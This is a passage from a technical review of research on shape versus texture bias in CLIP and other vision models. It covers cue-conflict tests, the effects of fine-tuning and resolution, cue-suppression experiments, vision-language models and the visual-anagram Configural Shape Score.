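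ViT-L/14 also has smaller patches than ViT-B/32, so it cuts a 224 by 224 pixel picture into 256 patches rather than 49. Smaller patches give the encoder a finer sample of the surface, which might favour texture. In Tu and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, the unmodified ViT-B/32 scored 57.5%, and the unmodified ViT-B/16, which has the same width and depth but smaller patches, scored 47.3%. Patch count can't be the whole explanation, though, because OpenAI's version of ViT-L/14 for 336 by 336 pixel pictures, which uses 576 patches, scores within a point of the 224-pixel version.

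### Fine-tuning on ImageNet

Developers often fine-tune CLIP's image encoder on ImageNet to raise its accuracy, but this removes much of its shape bias. Gavrikov and colleagues measured a shape bias of 59.8% for the 336-pixel ViT-L/14 with bare class names and 32.1% for a version fine-tuned on ImageNet. The two versions gave an answer matching one of the two cues on a similar share of images, 84% and 83%, but fine-tuning shifted answers from shape to texture. The model named the shape on 27% of images, down from 50%, and the texture on 56%, up from 34%.

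The ImageNet pictures or the change of training objective could be responsible. Ordinary fine-tuning drops the captions and trains the network with cross-entropy, the standard loss for choosing from a fixed list of labels. Tu and colleagues separated the two possible causes by fine-tuning on the same ImageNet pictures in several ways.

| Method | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning (zero-shot) | 57.5% | 47.3% |
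| Cross-entropy loss | 40.1% | 34.5% |
| Contrastive loss | 56.1% | 44.8% |
| CoOp (learns the prompt) | 54.9% | 47.2% |
| Tip-Adapter (adds a small module) | 57.9% | 48.7% |

CoOp and Tip-Adapter don't change the image encoder, so their stable scores are expected. The contrastive row is more informative because contrastive fine-tuning uses the same pictures and also updates the encoder, but keeps matching images to text. The model's shape bias falls by less than three points. Tu and colleagues conclude that ImageNet's pictures are probably not the main cause of the loss and that aligning images with text sustains the bias. Alternatively, contrastive fine-tuning may change the encoder less because it closely resembles the original training.

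Tu and colleagues also found an effect of input resolution during fine-tuning. They compared seven pairs of CLIP models, each pair sharing an architecture and a training collection but fine-tuned at different resolutions. The higher-resolution model had the lower shape bias in every pair, by six to 12 points. For a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION, the score fell from 45% at 224 pixels to 33% at 384. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet rose by at most two points, while accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet fell by one to six. Higher resolution shows more surface detail, and a network learning ImageNet's labels seems to use it. The unchanged score of OpenAI's 336-pixel model suggests that higher resolution lowers shape bias only when the training objective rewards using texture.

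### Texture first, shape later

Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Low-Level and Texture Human-CLIP Alignment*, followed an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 from its random starting weights to its 65th epoch of training. At each saved checkpoint, they ran a simplified cue-conflict test with only two captions per image, one naming the shape class and the other the texture class. The model has to pick one of them, so every answer matches either the shape or the texture.

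Texture bias was strongest early in training and then declined steadily, while accuracy on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, kept rising. Sensitivity to noise, measured as the proportion of that accuracy lost when the pictures contained random noise, also peaked early and then fell.

The model's agreement with people on image quality peaked in the early epochs and then declined, as its texture bias did. The study measured this agreement using photographs and distorted copies that people had rated for quality. Agreement is high if the model's vectors for a photograph and its copy stay close when people see little damage and move apart when people see a lot. The correlation between this agreement and texture bias across epochs was 0.85. This doesn't show that one causes the other, because two curves that both rise early and then drift down can easily have a high correlation,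 and the study followed a single model. But it does mean that a CLIP model can become more like people in its choice of shape over texture while becoming less like them in its response to small changes in a picture.

### Fading out the background

In *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, Tartaglini, Vong and Lake covered the textured background of each cue-conflict image with a white mask at six levels of opacity, from invisible to solid white. They ran the test without text. Each trial compared an anchor image with two others, one made from the same shape photograph and one made from the same texture picture. If the encoder's vector for the anchor was closer to that of the shape match, they counted the trial as a shape choice. Each network made 33,600 choices, 28 for each of the 1,200 images.

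On the original images, CLIP's ViT-B/16 strongly preferred texture. With a solid white background, it and the other pretrained vision transformer chose shape 70% to 80% of the time. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels went from choosing shape 2% of the time to slightly more than half the time.

CLIP prefers texture on the original images even though its zero-shot scores are close to 50% for ViT-B/16. The two tests use the image vector differently. Zero-shot classification depends only on how the vector aligns with 16 text vectors, while comparing images uses the whole vector, including any part that the class names don't capture. Surface pattern evidently takes up a large part of the vector even when zero-shot classification would choose the shape's class.

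Part of the shape preference on white backgrounds may be an artefact. A ResNet-50 with random weights also chose shape fairly often at every level of fading. Two images made from the same photograph place their objects in the same position, so overlapping pixels alone can make them similar. The researchers therefore shrank the objects to as little as 20% of their size and moved them to random places. All the networks still chose shape more often than chance. They chose it less often with unfamiliar shapes and textures, although the pretrained networks still chose it more often than untrained ones.

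The size of the textured area affects CLIP's score more than anything in the first table except the choice between a ResNet and a transformer. A shape bias of 46% describes how the model treats pictures whose backgrounds are covered in the conflicting texture. Most photographs and nearly all diagrams don't have such backgrounds.

### Vision-language models

Many vision-language models process pictures with a CLIP encoder, then use a small network to convert its output for a language model. Gavrikov and colleagues gave the cue-conflict images to more than 20 such models from 2023 and early 2024. In one test, they listed the 16 categories as lettered options and asked for a letter. In the other, they asked for a short description, which a separate text model then matched to a category.

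Shape bias on the multiple-choice test ranged from 48% for OpenAI's GPT-4V to 74% for one version of InstructBLIP, an openly available model. Models that could do both tests averaged 61.6% on multiple choice and 63.9% on descriptions. Descriptions matched the shape or the texture less often than multiple-choice answers did, mainly because many were too general to name any category.

These scores are close to those of the encoders. Gavrikov and colleagues compared 11 vision-language models with their encoders in zero-shot classification. The models scored between 9.5 points lower and 7.4 points higher than their encoders, and only four of the differences were statistically significant, two in each direction. LLaVA 1.5, another open model, allows a more controlled comparison because its developers trained it in two stages, first the connecting network alone and then the language model with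 it. Its shape bias on descriptions was 61.8% after the first stage and 61.4% after the second.

The language model does change the answers to individual images. Error consistency measures whether two models fail on the same images, where 0% is the level expected by chance and 100% means identical errors. Between the vision-language models and their encoders, it reached at most 79%. The language model's output also reflects mostly one cue, although the encoder supplies information about both. Three models that Gavrikov and colleagues examined put nearly all their probability on a single option. In LLaVA-NeXT 7B, a successor of LLaVA 1.5, the two most probable options were the shape and the texture on only 18% of the images.

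Prompts can still draw on that information. Gavrikov and colleagues asked models to identify the primary shape or the primary texture in the image, and had another language model search for better prompts, using the scores as feedback. InternVL-Chat 1.1 had a shape bias of 68% with a neutral prompt, and other prompts could lower it to 49% or raise it to 72%, with little change in accuracy. They ran the search on the test images, so the prompts it found may have less effect on new ones.

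People behave similarly. In the original experiment, their shape bias fell from 96% to about 70% when they were told to name the texture. Changing the images had a much larger effect than changing the prompt. LLaVA-NeXT 7B had a shape bias of 59% on the unaltered images, about 90% with noise hiding the surface detail, and 8% when the images were cut into small squares and shuffled.

### Where the bias comes from

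Captions usually name the object, and the word "cat" applies to cats of every colour and coat. An encoder that has to match the word with pictures may therefore gain more from outline and parts than from a particular fur. The fine-tuning results support this explanation, since the shape bias survived when images were still matched to text. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) adds language guidance to ordinary supervised training. On cue-conflict images built from TinyImageNet, a small version of ImageNet, standard encoders answered mostly by texture, while encoders with language guidance shifted markedly towards shape.

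However, a model can score high without being trained on captions. Vishniakov and colleagues cite a supervised vision transformer with 22 billion parameters that reached 87%. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the self-supervised encoder DINOv2 showed a shape preference both on their own test and on the cue-conflict images. Most OpenCLIP encoders showed no clear preference on the cue-conflict images.

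The highest shape-bias scores come from models that generate images from text. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) used three of them as classifiers by testing which class description best accounts for an image. Google's Imagen scored 99%, Stable Diffusion 93% and Google's Parti 92%. Training on text may not be the reason, because Imagen and Stable Diffusion also learn by removing noise from images, and Gavrikov and colleagues note that adding similar noise during training greatly raises the shape bias of an ordinary ResNet. Noise can't explain Parti's score, because Parti doesn't work by removing it.

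In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) compared 52 models with people on 17 sets of altered images, including the cue-conflict set. CLIP's ViT-B/32 was unusually close to people, both in accuracy and in which images it got wrong. The amount of data didn't seem to explain this, because a network trained on 300 million pictures without captions was just as accurate on the altered images but made different mistakes from people. Better labels didn't explain it either, since a new ResNet-50 trained on all 1.3 million ImageNet pictures, relabeled by CLIP, was no more robust than an ordinary one. A ResNet-50 trained with CLIP's objective did very poorly. They concluded that the objective and the architecture work together, and that neither is enough alone.

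The ResNet-50 row in the first table fits that conclusion. This network was trained on CLIP's 400 million varied pictures and their captions, but its shape bias was no higher than that of a network trained on ImageNet. Varied data and captions therefore can't be enough by themselves to raise shape bias. How much each contributes in a transformer is harder to say, because the supervised and captioned models in the table learned from different pictures. Vishniakov and colleagues point out that they couldn't control for this, since they used models that others had already trained. Settling it would take two identical transformers trained on the same pictures, one with captions and one with labels.

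## Removing one cue at a time instead of setting cues against each other

The cue-conflict test shows which cue a network follows when shape and texture disagree, but not how much accuracy it would lose if one of them were missing. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) suppressed shape, texture or colour in photographs, one at a time, and measured how much accuracy people and networks lost.

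Besides the silhouettes on the answer buttons, they objected to the textured backgrounds of the 2018 images, because a convolutional network adds up local evidence from every position, including the background. Style transfer also copies colour as well as texture. A network may follow the more conspicuous cue when two cues conflict and still rely mainly on the other one in normal photographs.

### What each operation removes

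To suppress shape, Burgert and colleagues cut a 224-by-224-pixel photograph into a grid of equal squares and shuffle them. In a 3 by 3 grid, each square is about 75 pixels wide, enough to hold a cat's ear or a car's wheel, so shuffling destroys the global shape but leaves many parts whole. In a 6 by 6 grid, the squares are about 37 pixels wide, so the cuts also run through parts and damage local shape. The finer shuffle also destroys the global arrangement, so its "local shape" score reflects both losses.

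To suppress texture they use a bilateral filter, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. The weight of neighbour $q$ for pixel $p$ is

$$w(p,q)=\exp\left(-\frac{\|p-q\|^2}{2\sigma_s^2}-\frac{(I_p-I_q)^2}{2\sigma_c^2}\right),$$

where $I$ is the pixel's value. The weight falls with distance and also with the difference in value. At their setting of $\sigma_c = 170$, on a scale from 0 to 255, a difference of 20 reduces the weight by less than 1%, while a difference of 255 reduces it by about two thirds. Strands of fur therefore blend together, but a dark cat keeps most of its edge against a white wall. To suppress colour, they convert the photograph to greyscale.

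They checked the operations on 800 ImageNet photographs. They used two measures for texture, the variance of brightness within small windows and the share of the image's energy in fine detail. They used two more for shape, comparing the edges and brightness gradients of the altered picture with those of the original. The table gives the average of each pair, where 1 means no loss.

| Operation | Texture remaining | Shape remaining |
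|---|---|---|
| Bilateral filter | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Shuffling a 6 by 6 grid | 1.00 | 0.18 |

They chose the bilateral filter because it preserves more of the shape than an ordinary blur, although it removes less texture. They didn't report this check for the 3 by 3 shuffle or for greyscale. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, later found that greyscale leaves all four measures above 0.99.

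The shuffling scores are less informative than they look. Burgert and colleagues cap the texture measures at 1, so those measures can't register the fine detail that the new edges between squares add. The shape measures compare pixels at the same position, so they drop whenever the content moves. When Jiang and colleagues shifted a picture sideways by five pixels, the shape measures fell sharply even though the object hadn't changed.

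### How much accuracy people and networks lose

The test set had 50 photographs for each of 16 everyday categories. Twenty people saw each photograph for 200 milliseconds, followed by a burst of noise, then picked a category from an alphabetical grid of names or clicked "not clear". Each person saw only one version of a photograph, so nobody could recognise a shuffled photograph from having seen the intact one. For the networks, the researchers added up the probabilities of all the ImageNet classes in a category and accepted the answer only if the sum exceeded 0.5.

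They report the results as relative accuracy:

$$\text{relative accuracy}=\frac{\text{accuracy on altered photographs}}{\text{accuracy on the originals}}.$$

ResNet-50 recognised 95.4% of the original photographs, and its relative accuracy after the 6 by 6 shuffle was 0.276, so it recognised about $0.276 \times 95.4\% \approx 26\%$ of the shuffled ones. An appendix labels some of the same figures as plain accuracies, but they are more plausibly ratios, because otherwise CLIP would do better on shuffled photographs (0.959) than on intact ones (0.936).

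| | Accuracy on originals | 3 by 3 shuffle | 6 by 6 shuffle | Texture filtered | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 95% | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 93% | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet-21K labels | 93% | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| DeiT-B, ImageNet labels | 93% | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
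| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 94% | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The standard ResNet-50 lost 20% of its accuracy when the filter smoothed away texture and 72% when the 6 by 6 shuffle broke up local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, and that this reliance may explain the apparent texture bias in the cue-conflict test.

The same architecture did much better with a modern training recipe, which uses longer training and stronger augmentation. Part of that gain may arise because modern recipes erase rectangles from training pictures or paste in pieces of others. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that networks trained this way may cope with shuffling because they have already seen something similar.

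The losses also depend on the task. On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, which are harder to tell apart than 16 broad categories, a ResNet-50 averaged a relative accuracy of 0.24 after the 6 by 6 shuffle and 0.62 after filtering. Local shape mattered more than texture for 88% of the classes. Corn, zebras, spider's webs and stone walls, which have distinctive surface patterns, were among the classes least affected by shuffling. For the same architecture trained on aerial and satellite images, filtering out texture caused large losses.

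### CLIP barely needs the global arrangement

CLIP comes closest to human performance. Its scores on both shuffles fall within the 95% confidence interval around the human score, and it is clearly lower only on filtered texture, at 0.95 against 0.98. Burgert and colleagues suggest that training on captions makes a network more sensitive to a picture's meaning and less sensitive to low-level detail. Their table is weak evidence for that, because DeiT-B, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels without captions, is within three points of CLIP in every column.

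It is also unclear which CLIP they tested. They took the model from a public library and scored it on ImageNet's classes, but didn't name the version. They list 86.6 million parameters, which matches the encoder in Hugging Face's *Model card for vit_base_patch16_clip_224.openai_ft_in1k*. That encoder was fine-tuned on ImageNet labels, which lowers CLIP's shape bias. But in their appendix, they describe the model's ImageNet accuracy as zero-shot.

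Whichever version it was, CLIP lost only about 4% of its accuracy when the nine large squares were shuffled, so its recognition of ordinary photographs doesn't depend on global arrangement alone. An ear, a paw and some fur are usually enough to choose "cat" from 16 categories, wherever they appear in the frame.

The loss is larger in a harder test. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026, *What Does CLIP Learn for Regional Geolocalization?*) ran zero-shot classification with a ViT-L/14 on 2,000 photographs from Caltech101, which covers about a hundred kinds of object.

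| Size of shuffled squares | Accuracy | Relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No shuffling | 89.7% | 1.00 |
| 64 pixels | 78.6% | 0.88 |
| 32 pixels | 61.4% | 0.68 |
| 16 pixels | 33.9% | 0.38 |

With 64-pixel squares, slightly smaller than the 75-pixel squares of the 3 by 3 grid, the model lost 12% of its accuracy, three times as much as in the other study. It had to choose among 102 labels instead of 16, and the photographs in the 16-category test were unusually easy, since Burgert and colleagues mostly picked photographs that a ResNet-50 classified with the greatest confidence. Such photographs probably contain several cues that are each enough to identify the object, so removing one lowers accuracy only a little.

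Matching pictures with whole captions doesn't seem to require much information about spatial arrangement either. In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) cut test photographs into nine squares, shuffled them, and had CLIP and three other models match them with their captions. Most of the models did nearly as well as with the intact photographs. The captions describe whole scenes, but the presence of a horse and some grass is usually enough to pick out the right one. Since CLIP's training is the same matching task on a larger scale, they argue that it does little to make the model learn how a scene is arranged.

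### Why shuffling and filtering are hard to compare

A network may fail on shuffled pictures because of the edges between squares, which natural photographs don't contain. To test this, Burgert and colleagues copied the grid lines of a shuffled picture onto the intact original. For an 8 by 8 grid, the standard ResNet-50 scored 0.54 with the lines alone and 0.07 with real shuffling, so the lines account for a good deal of the drop but not all of it. ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network, scored 0.91 with the lines and 0.35 with shuffling. The control didn't include CLIP.

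Shuffling an image's patches preserves texture as well as local shape. *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation* (2021) reports that vision transformers trained only on images with rearranged or otherwise altered patches had a texture bias 5 to 31 points higher on cue-conflict images. A network that still recognises a shuffled cat may therefore be using the texture of its fur as much as the shape of its ears.

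More generally, Jiang and colleagues point out that the drop in accuracy depends both on how much the network relies on a cue and on how much useful information the operation destroys. A 72% loss from shuffling and a 20% loss from filtering are weak evidence about which cue matters more, unless we know how much each operation destroys.

They therefore estimated the damage without using the networks under test. They described each picture by a fixed set of hand-designed measurements of its detail at several scales and positions, then calculated

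$$J=\frac{\text{spread between the categories}}{\text{spread within the categories}}.$$

A high $J$ means that cats, cars and clocks form tight, well-separated groups. The damage index is $1 - J_{\text{altered}}/J_{\text{original}}$. If $J$ is 2.0 for the originals, 1.5 after a blur and 1.0 after a distortion, the indices are 0.25 and 0.5. A fair comparison would need a stronger blur or a milder distortion to make the indices match.

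Jiang and colleagues varied the strength of a Gaussian blur, which suppresses texture, and of a smooth warp, which suppresses shape without creating block edges. At equal damage, all five convolutional networks they tested, including ResNet-50, lost more accuracy from the blur. This reverses the finding that shape matters more to these networks. But blurring also weakens outlines, as the first table shows, so some of that loss may be a loss of shape. The index also depends on the chosen measurements, and Jiang and colleagues say it doesn't guarantee a clean separation of the two cues.

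They report that CLIP retains 85% of its accuracy after blurring, 86% after warping and 95% in greyscale, each at a single setting. The similar results for blurring and warping aren't evidence that CLIP relies equally on texture and shape, because they didn't match how much damage the two changes did.

### Preferring, depending on and being able to use a cue

The cue-conflict and suppression results can both be right because they measure different things. A network prefers a cue if it follows that cue when the cues disagree. It depends on a cue if its accuracy falls when the cue is missing. It can use a cue if it can recognise objects from that cue alone.

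Suppose a classifier gives a class 3 points if the shape matches and 2 points if the texture matches, then picks the class with the most points. An ordinary cat photograph gives "cat" 5 points. "Cat" still wins with 3 points if the texture is removed, and with 2 if the shape is removed. When the picture has a cat's shape and an elephant's skin, "cat" beats "elephant" by 3 to 2. This classifier gives shape more weight when the cues conflict, but its accuracy wouldn't fall if an experimenter removed either cue alone, because the other is enough to identify the class.

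People lost only about 3% of their accuracy after the 3 by 3 shuffle, close to CLIP's 4%, even though they can see how the parts of an object fit together. CLIP's small loss therefore shows that ordinary photographs contain enough other information for it to recognize objects without using global shape, but not that CLIP is unable to use it.

To test whether a network can use a cue, researchers remove the others. Burgert and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 this way, suppressing two cues at a time. Accuracy was highest when only shape remained, lower when only texture remained, and close to zero when only colour remained. Kim and colleagues also present one cue at a time in REFINED-BIAS. But in both experiments, the remaining shape includes local contours as well as the overall outline. Isolating global shape requires two pictures that contain the same pieces and differ only in their arrangement,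 as visual anagrams do.

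## Visual anagrams: the same patches in two arrangements

A visual anagram is a pair of pictures made from the same square pieces in different orders, like two words spelled with the same letters. One order might show a wolf and the other an elephant. Both pictures contain the same bits of fur and outline, so they differ only in arrangement. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Fel, Konkle and Alvarez (2025) use such pairs to test whether a network can recognise an object from the arrangement of its parts.

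### How one set of pieces comes to show two animals

Geng, Park and Owens published the method in 2024. It uses a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a picture by repeatedly estimating which part of the current image is noise and removing some of it. A text prompt steers the estimate.

To draw an anagram, the program makes two estimates at every step. For the first, it gives the model the canvas as it stands and a prompt for a wolf. For the second, it cuts the canvas into 16 squares, puts them in a different order, and gives the model this rearranged canvas with a prompt for an elephant. It then moves the squares of the second estimate back to their original places and adds the two together. If $z$ is the canvas, $\epsilon$ the model's noise estimate and $\Pi$ the rearrangement, the combined estimate is

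$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon(z, \text{wolf}) + \Pi^{-1}\big(\epsilon(\Pi(z), \text{elephant})\big).$$

Every step pulls each square towards something that fits both pictures. A dark curve can become the edge of the wolf's ear in one order and part of the elephant's leg in the other. Both orders stay fixed throughout, so the finished picture can be cut into the same squares and rearranged to show the other animal.

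Doshi and colleagues asked for every animal in the same style, "simple black paint texture on a grey background". The pictures are 256 pixels wide, so each of the 16 pieces is 64 pixels wide, several times the width of a vision transformer's patches. The nine animals are bear, bunny, cat, elephant, frog, lizard, tiger, turtle and wolf. The test has 72 anagram pairs, as many as there are ordered pairings of two different animals ($9 \times 8$).

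The two pictures differ slightly from perfect rearrangements of each other by the time a network processes them. Doshi and colleagues crop each picture to its central 224 × 224 pixels, which trims 16 pixels from every side, so a piece at the border loses a strip that is visible when the same piece sits in the middle.

### The Configural Shape Score

The Configural Shape Score is the share of anagram pairs in which a model names both objects correctly:

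$$\text{CSS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[f(x_i^{(1)}) = y_i^{(1)} \text{ and } f(x_i^{(2)}) = y_i^{(2)}\right].$$

Here $x_i^{(1)}$ and $x_i^{(2)}$ are the two pictures of pair $i$, $y_i^{(1)}$ and $y_i^{(2)}$ are the right answers, $f$ is the model, and $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. A model that guesses at random among nine animals gets both pictures right with probability $1/9 \times 1/9 = 1/81$, or about 1.2%, which is less than one pair out of 72.

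Requiring both answers matters because a network that responds only to the pieces will give the same answer twice, so it could be right on half of the individual pictures and still score zero. The rule can also make the score much lower than accuracy on individual pictures. A model that scores 24% may have named up to 62% of the pictures correctly, if it got exactly one right in every pair it failed.

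Doshi and colleagues measured human performance by showing people all 144 pictures in random order. Each picture appeared for 750 milliseconds, followed by half a second of visual noise, and then the participant chose one of nine icons.

Most of the models named the animals using a classifier that scores each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Doshi and colleagues assigned a group of these classes to each animal, took the highest score in each group, and counted the animal with the highest of these scores as the model's answer. The groups are broad, and the one for "tiger" has eight classes, including lion and cheetah.

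Self-supervised encoders have no built-in classifier. For DINOv2, Doshi and colleagues used the classifier its developers supply. For masked autoencoders, CLIP and EVA-CLIP, they used fine-tuned ImageNet classifiers from timm, a public software library. They used zero-shot classification only for the SigLIP models.

### What 86 models scored

| Model | Trained on | ImageNet accuracy | Configural Shape Score | Pairs out of 72 |
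|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | captions | 75.0% | 77.8% | 56 |
| EVA-CLIP G/14 | captions | – | 77.8% | 56 |
| DINOv2-B/14 | images only | 84.1% | 61.1% | 44 |
| ViT-B/16 | labels | 76.4% | 23.6% | 17 |
| ResNet-50 | labels | – | 16.7% | 12 |

SigLIP and the supervised ViT-B/16 are almost equally accurate on ImageNet, yet SigLIP solved more than three times as many anagrams. The best models came close to the human level. A second set of 1,440 pairs gave scores that correlated at 0.99 with those from the first across all 86 models, so the ranking doesn't depend on the small number of pairs in the first set.

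The SigLIP result bears most directly on CLIP because SigLIP also learns from captions with two encoders. Here it had to name the animals by comparing image and text vectors, so its pooled embedding must carry enough about the arrangement of the pieces to separate a wolf from an elephant, in a form that a text description can match. It had been unclear whether an encoder of this kind could use global arrangement at all, because CLIP still recognises many photographs after they are shuffled.

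There is less evidence on CLIP itself. The 86 models include six CLIP encoders: OpenAI's ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14, a larger ViT-H/14 trained on two billion LAION pairs, and versions of the last two with further training on ImageNet-12K, a collection of labelled photographs. Doshi and colleagues plot these models' scores, like the human score, without giving the numbers. They list DINOv2, SigLIP and EVA-CLIP as the highest-scoring groups, but not the original CLIP. The CLIP scores also come from ImageNet classifiers. In timm, the encoder in such a classifier has usually been fine-tuned on ImageNet, the same treatment that lowered CLIP's shape bias. The scores may therefore be weak evidence about the embedding that CLIP compares with captions.

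Captions aren't necessary for a high score either, since DINOv2 gets one without them. Doshi and colleagues suggest that these methods all train for agreement between a part and the whole. DINOv2 trains a network given a small crop to match the output of a copy given a larger view. In CLIP-style training, the encoder often gets a crop of a picture whose caption describes the whole. This explanation is plausible, but they compared existing models that also differ in their training pictures, and didn't vary the objective alone.

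Architecture accounts for some of the gap. The supervised ViT-B/16 in the table adds a learned position vector to each patch at the input. Variants with rotary position embedding, which makes the attention between two patches depend on the distance and direction between them, scored about 51%. Another form of relative position encoding gave 39%. If these variants were otherwise trained alike, changing how a supervised network handles positions can more than double its score.

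### Why a higher shape bias hardly moves the score

Doshi and colleagues tested three methods known to raise shape bias: training on stylised pictures, adversarial training, and top-k sparsity, which lets only the most active units in each layer pass on their output. All three raised shape bias substantially but had little or no effect on the Configural Shape Score. For example, as adversarial training grew stronger, shape bias kept rising while the Configural Shape Score stayed flat.

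The cue-conflict score can rise just because a network gives fewer texture answers, but an anagram has no competing texture to ignore. A network that has learned to ignore texture may still depend on local contours, which are the same in both arrangements.

Wen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?*, found direct signs of this. They mapped which pixels most affected the output of a ResNet-50 trained with stylised pictures. For an owl, these pixels were often around a single eye. An eye still looks like an eye after a change of painting style, so it is a reliable clue in stylised pictures, but it doesn't help distinguish two animals that share the same eye.

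Across all 86 models, the two scores correlate at 0.64, which means that each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. Doshi and colleagues used a corrected form of shape bias for this comparison:

$$\sqrt{\frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}}+N_{\text{texture}}}} \times \sqrt{\frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{total}}}}.$$

The second factor lowers the score of a network that recognises few shapes. Of the two networks with a plain shape bias of 80%, the one that names the shape on 8% of the images gets a corrected score of 0.25, and the one that names it on 80% gets 0.80. So the anagram test and the cue-conflict test disagree about many models even after the most obvious flaw in the ratio is corrected.

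The Configural Shape Score also predicts other abilities better than shape bias does. Its correlation with accuracy on noisy pictures is 0.81, compared with 0.62 for shape bias. On a test of whether a model relies on the object or on its background, the correlations are 0.76 and 0.32. The models differ in many other ways, so these correlations don't show that sensitivity to arrangement makes a network robust.

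### Which layers need distant patches

In a vision transformer, patches exchange information only through attention. Doshi and colleagues used this to find where in the network the arrangement of patches is computed. They restricted attention in one layer of DINOv2-B/14 at a time, without retraining the model, which divides a picture into a 16-by-16 grid of patches.

In the first condition, each patch could attend only to patches within one or two steps, counting horizontal and vertical steps together. With a two-step limit, a patch in the middle of the picture can attend to 13 patches, including itself. Each piece of the anagram is between four and five patches wide, so a patch could attend to patches in its own piece and the near part of a neighbouring one, but not to distant parts of the animal. In the second condition, each patch could attend only to patches farther away than that. The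 class token could attend to everything in both conditions.

For each layer, they measured the cosine between the class token and its original value, and counted how many anagrams the network still solved. Keeping only nearby patches did great damage in the middle layers and much less in the early and late ones. Keeping only distant patches changed almost nothing in any layer. They interpret this to mean that early layers describe each patch, middle layers revise that description using distant parts of the image, and late layers collect the results. The supervised ViT-B/16, which had a low score, depended less on distant patches.

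Later layers in a deep network can make up for a change to one layer, so its effect may be too small to notice. In a second experiment in *When Models See Wholes*, Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026) therefore blocked long-range attention in every layer up to a given one, or in every layer after it, for four sizes of DINOv2. The loss that the remaining layers could not make up for was again largest in the middle layers, which they call "causally indispensable".

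However, for a central patch, the first condition removes 243 of the 256 patches, while the second removes only 13. Some of the damage in the first condition could come from losing so many patches, regardless of their position. Leaving each patch with 13 distant patches chosen at random would separate the effect of how many patches are removed from the effect of which ones.

A different analysis doesn't require any tampering with the network. Doshi and colleagues compared the vectors of three kinds of picture pairs:

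- the same pieces showing different animals, as in an anagram
- different pieces showing different animals
- different pieces showing the same animal

In the early layers of EVA-CLIP G/14, pictures made of the same pieces had the most similar vectors. Just past the middle, the vectors for pictures of the same animal started to become more similar. In the last layers these were the most alike, and sharing pieces no longer made any difference. In ResNet-50, the vectors for a wolf and an elephant built from the same pieces stayed more alike than those for two wolves, right up to the last layer. Like CLIP, EVA-CLIP learns from captions with a contrastive loss, so its results are the closest the study comes to showing how an encoder like CLIP comes to represent arrangement.

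*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) looks at what DINOv2 has in its middle layers that a supervised ViT-B/16 lacks. It splits each patch token into three parts:

$$\text{token}_p(x) = \mu + \mu_p + c_p(x).$$

Here $\mu$ is the average over all pictures and positions, $\mu_p$ is what position $p$ adds on average across pictures, and $c_p(x)$ is the remainder, which depends on the content of picture $x$. In DINOv2, the position parts $\mu_p$ kept the layout of a two-dimensional sheet through all 12 layers, with neighbouring patches next to each other. In the supervised network, they had collapsed almost to a line by layer 5. The content part also changed more from layer to layer in DINOv2, as one would expect if the token for an eye gradually came to include information about the face around it. The comparison covers only two models, neither trained on captions,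 and doesn't test whether the collapse causes the low anagram score.

### Could a network cheat at the seams?

Rearranging the patches creates new contours where they meet. A network might detect that two edges now form an ear, for example, without learning anything about the whole animal. Doshi and colleagues tested this possibility with BagNets, which use only small windows of the image. A window can lie across a seam, so a BagNet would pick up such clues if they were enough.

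| Network | Window | ImageNet accuracy | Pairs solved out of 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 9 pixels | 41.4% | 2 |
| BagNet-17 | 17 pixels | 55.1% | 1 |
| BagNet-33 | 33 pixels | 61.3% | 4 |

Guessing would solve about one pair, so small-scale clues at the seams are of almost no use. The control doesn't rule out larger clues, because a 33-pixel window is only about half as wide as a piece. An elephant's head, for example, might extend over four pieces without filling the picture. A network that recognised the head and ignored the body would be using the arrangement of several pieces, but not the shape of the whole animal.

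The uniform black paint may also cause the models trouble, since few training photographs look like it. Doshi and colleagues answer that even models with poor scores often named single anagram pictures correctly but had difficulty getting both members of a pair right.

### Earlier tests of arrangement

In 2022, Baker and Elder disrupted the global shape of silhouettes by cutting them in half across the middle, flipping the lower half and rejoining the two. Elder's university, York, reported that they called the results "Frankensteins". They concluded that deep networks miss the configural part of human shape perception, which is how the parts fit together. However, flipping half of a symmetrical shape changes nothing, and a plain black silhouette can hide subtler differences in how parts are arranged. In a forerunner of the anagram study, *Configural-Shape Representation in Deep Neural Networks*,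 Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2024) proposed a "configural shape index" because shape bias captures only the relative importance of shape and texture.

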